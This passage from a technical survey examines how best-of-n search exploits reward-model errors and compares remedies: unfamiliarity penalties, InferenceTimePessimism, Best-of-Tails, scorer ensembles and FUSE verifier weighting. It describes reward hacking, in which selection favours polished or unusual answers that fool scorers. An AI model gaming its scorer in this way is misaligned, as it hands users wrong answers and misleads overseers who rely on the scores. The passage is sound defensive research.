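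Accuracy depended on which features the small network learned to predict. At n = 512, the best accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with the outputs of a random network. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse, apparently because it could predict the features of unusual answers too.

The supporting theorem assumes that the scorer scores some features of an answer correctly but also counts irrelevant ones, and that all features are normally distributed. Best-of-n then gets a fixed share of the achievable quality, for example 71% if the irrelevant features contribute as much variance as the relevant ones. With an accurate enough penalty, the share approaches 100% as n grows. But in this model quality never falls as n grows, even without a penalty, so the theorem explains how a penalty can make search more efficient but not how it prevents the declines in the experiments.

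*From Curiosity to Caution* also argues that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative, because limiting the whole distribution penalises unusual answers whether or not the scorer is wrong about them. The paper's main experiments don't test this claim because they don't include InferenceTimePessimism. Its own penalty doesn't check whether the scorer is wrong about an unusual answer either.

### Adapting to the tail of the scores

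Hsu and colleagues argue that the right degree of caution varies between prompts. Their method, Best-of-Tails, scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and picks a candidate at random with weight

(1 + (α − 1)·score/t)^(1/(α − 1)),

where t is a temperature. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 they are linear, which is much more cautious. With t = 0.1, a candidate scoring 0.9 is 20 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.6 under exponential weights, but only 1.4 times as likely under linear ones.

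The method sets α for each prompt with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails. It takes the K highest of the n scores, where K is about √n, and computes each one's distance from the maximum of 1. It then divides the next score's distance by each of these distances and averages the logarithms of the ratios to get the estimate κ. The method sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. For example, with 16 candidates, K is 4. If the top four scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fifth is 0.6, their distances are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and κ is 0.84. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.89, close to the linear rule.

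One objection to Best-of-Tails is that κ describes the tail of the scores, while the damage depends on the scorer's errors. Like any method that uses only scores, it can't distinguish top answers that are right, which call for best-of-n, from those that are wrong, which call for a nearly random pick.

The score distribution still matters in a more limited way. It determines how strongly the weights concentrate on a few candidates, and so how much a given average error could hurt, but applying the theory still requires knowing the size of that error, ε. When κ is large and t = 0.1, the bound from Hsu and colleagues includes a penalty of 25ε/κ for this concentration under exponential weights. That figure comes from a loose approximation, and the term's exact value is about 1.1ε/κ. Linear weights reduce the penalty to 0.2ε/κ but also reduce the gain in average score by 0.45/κ. Using the exact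 value, linear weights have the better bound only if ε exceeds about 0.5, which is the error of a scorer that gives every answer 0.5, whether right or wrong. A heavy tail of scores is therefore not enough to justify the more cautious linear weights.

In experiments with up to 1,024 candidates, Best-of-Tails nonetheless reached higher true quality than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the declines of best-of-n, across several base models and reward models. The Hill estimates may have been informative on these tasks, or a compromise between exponential and linear weights may work well for most prompts, whatever their tails. The fixed rules in the main comparison were all at one extreme or the other, so a fixed α of 1.5 would be a useful test.

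Hsu and colleagues also report that InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early, but the formula they give for it leaves out the cut-off c. Without c, a candidate scoring 0.9 can never be more than 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.6, however aggressive the setting. If the experiments used this formula, the result doesn't apply to the original method and so isn't evidence that it is too conservative.

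They warn that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates and can be inaccurate when the scores form more than one cluster. The scores of right and wrong answers often form separate clusters.

### Combining scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores makes it harder for an answer to win by fooling one of them. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce it without eliminating it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recounts that, in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, ensembles helped more when the reward models already differed before fine-tuning than when they differed only in their fine-tuning. Every member still shared some errors, which the search could exploit.

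Afrin and Shihab calculate what shared errors cost. If J scorers have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent scorers would.

| Correlation ρ | 3 scorers | 10 scorers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

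In the earlier normal model, where quality and error have equal variance, best-of-100 with one scorer reaches a true quality of 1.77. Averaging ten scorers whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5 raises this to 2.01, and adding more such scorers cannot raise it above 2.05. A perfect scorer would give 2.51.

A more cautious rule ranks each answer by its lowest score, so an answer wins only if every scorer rates it highly. Suppose each of three scorers badly overrates 1% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three overrate the same answer one time in a million, and the chance that 1,000 candidates include such an answer is 0.1%. If half of each scorer's errors are shared by all three, that chance is more than 99%.

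Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal these shared errors, so finding them requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, its mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the scorers. Two outside measures with independent mistakes, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, can correct for this.

A simple average also gives a poor scorer as much influence as a good one. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates each verifier's reliability without labels, from patterns of agreement between the verifiers. Suppose half the answers are right, three verifiers each output +1 or −1, and their mistakes are independent once we know whether an answer is right. The covariance between two verifiers is then the product of their strengths, where strength is accuracy minus error rate. Covariances of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10 imply strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and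 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of 80%, 75% and 60%. When the share of right answers is unknown, the method also uses patterns among three verifiers at a time.

Real verifiers violate the independence assumption. In tests by Lee and colleagues, an older method that relied fully on that assumption did worse than a simple average in seven of ten settings. FUSE instead chooses pass thresholds that make the verifiers' outputs look as independent as possible. It then estimates how likely each answer is to be right and uses these estimates in place of labels to learn how much weight to give each verifier.

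FUSE typically matched or beat methods that use some labels, including on graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, it did no better than a simple average of the available verifiers, which was already close to the best possible combination.

FUSE still can't identify an error that most verifiers share. If they all respond to how polished an answer is, their outputs could be independent given its polish. FUSE would then accurately estimate how well each verifier detects polish and return polished answers. It also assumes that more than half of the verifiers do better than chance, which the scores can't confirm.

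### Choosing a remedy by the information available

| Available information | Main options | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True-quality labels | Choose n directly, use HedgeTune, or tune InferenceTimePessimism or a penalty | Errors too rare to appear among the labelled candidates |
| Several scorers | Average them, take the lowest score, or weight them with FUSE | Errors that the scorers share |
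| One scorer, including its internal features | Penalise unusual outputs | Wrong answers that look familiar |
| Scores alone | Keep n small, or use Best-of-Tails or label-free stopping | High scores that belong to wrong answers |

A sensible first step is to use a few hundred labels to compare several scorers at several search budgets. This needs no new method and shows whether quality declines as the budget grows. If quality peaks early, the scorer is ranking the top candidates poorly, and a penalty or another scorer could improve quality more than softer selection would. Labels on new prompts can then show whether it did.

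The published gains are harder to reproduce without labels, because each method has settings that must be chosen. InferenceTimePessimism needs β, the unfamiliarity penalty needs a weight, and Best-of-Tails needs both t and κ₀. Huang and colleagues reported results for the best β. On GSM8K, accuracy with the unfamiliarity penalty at n = 512 ranged from 72.5% to 81.0% depending on the weight. A developer who has only scores must guess these settings, and a small search budget is the easiest choice to defend because it limits exposure to rare errors.
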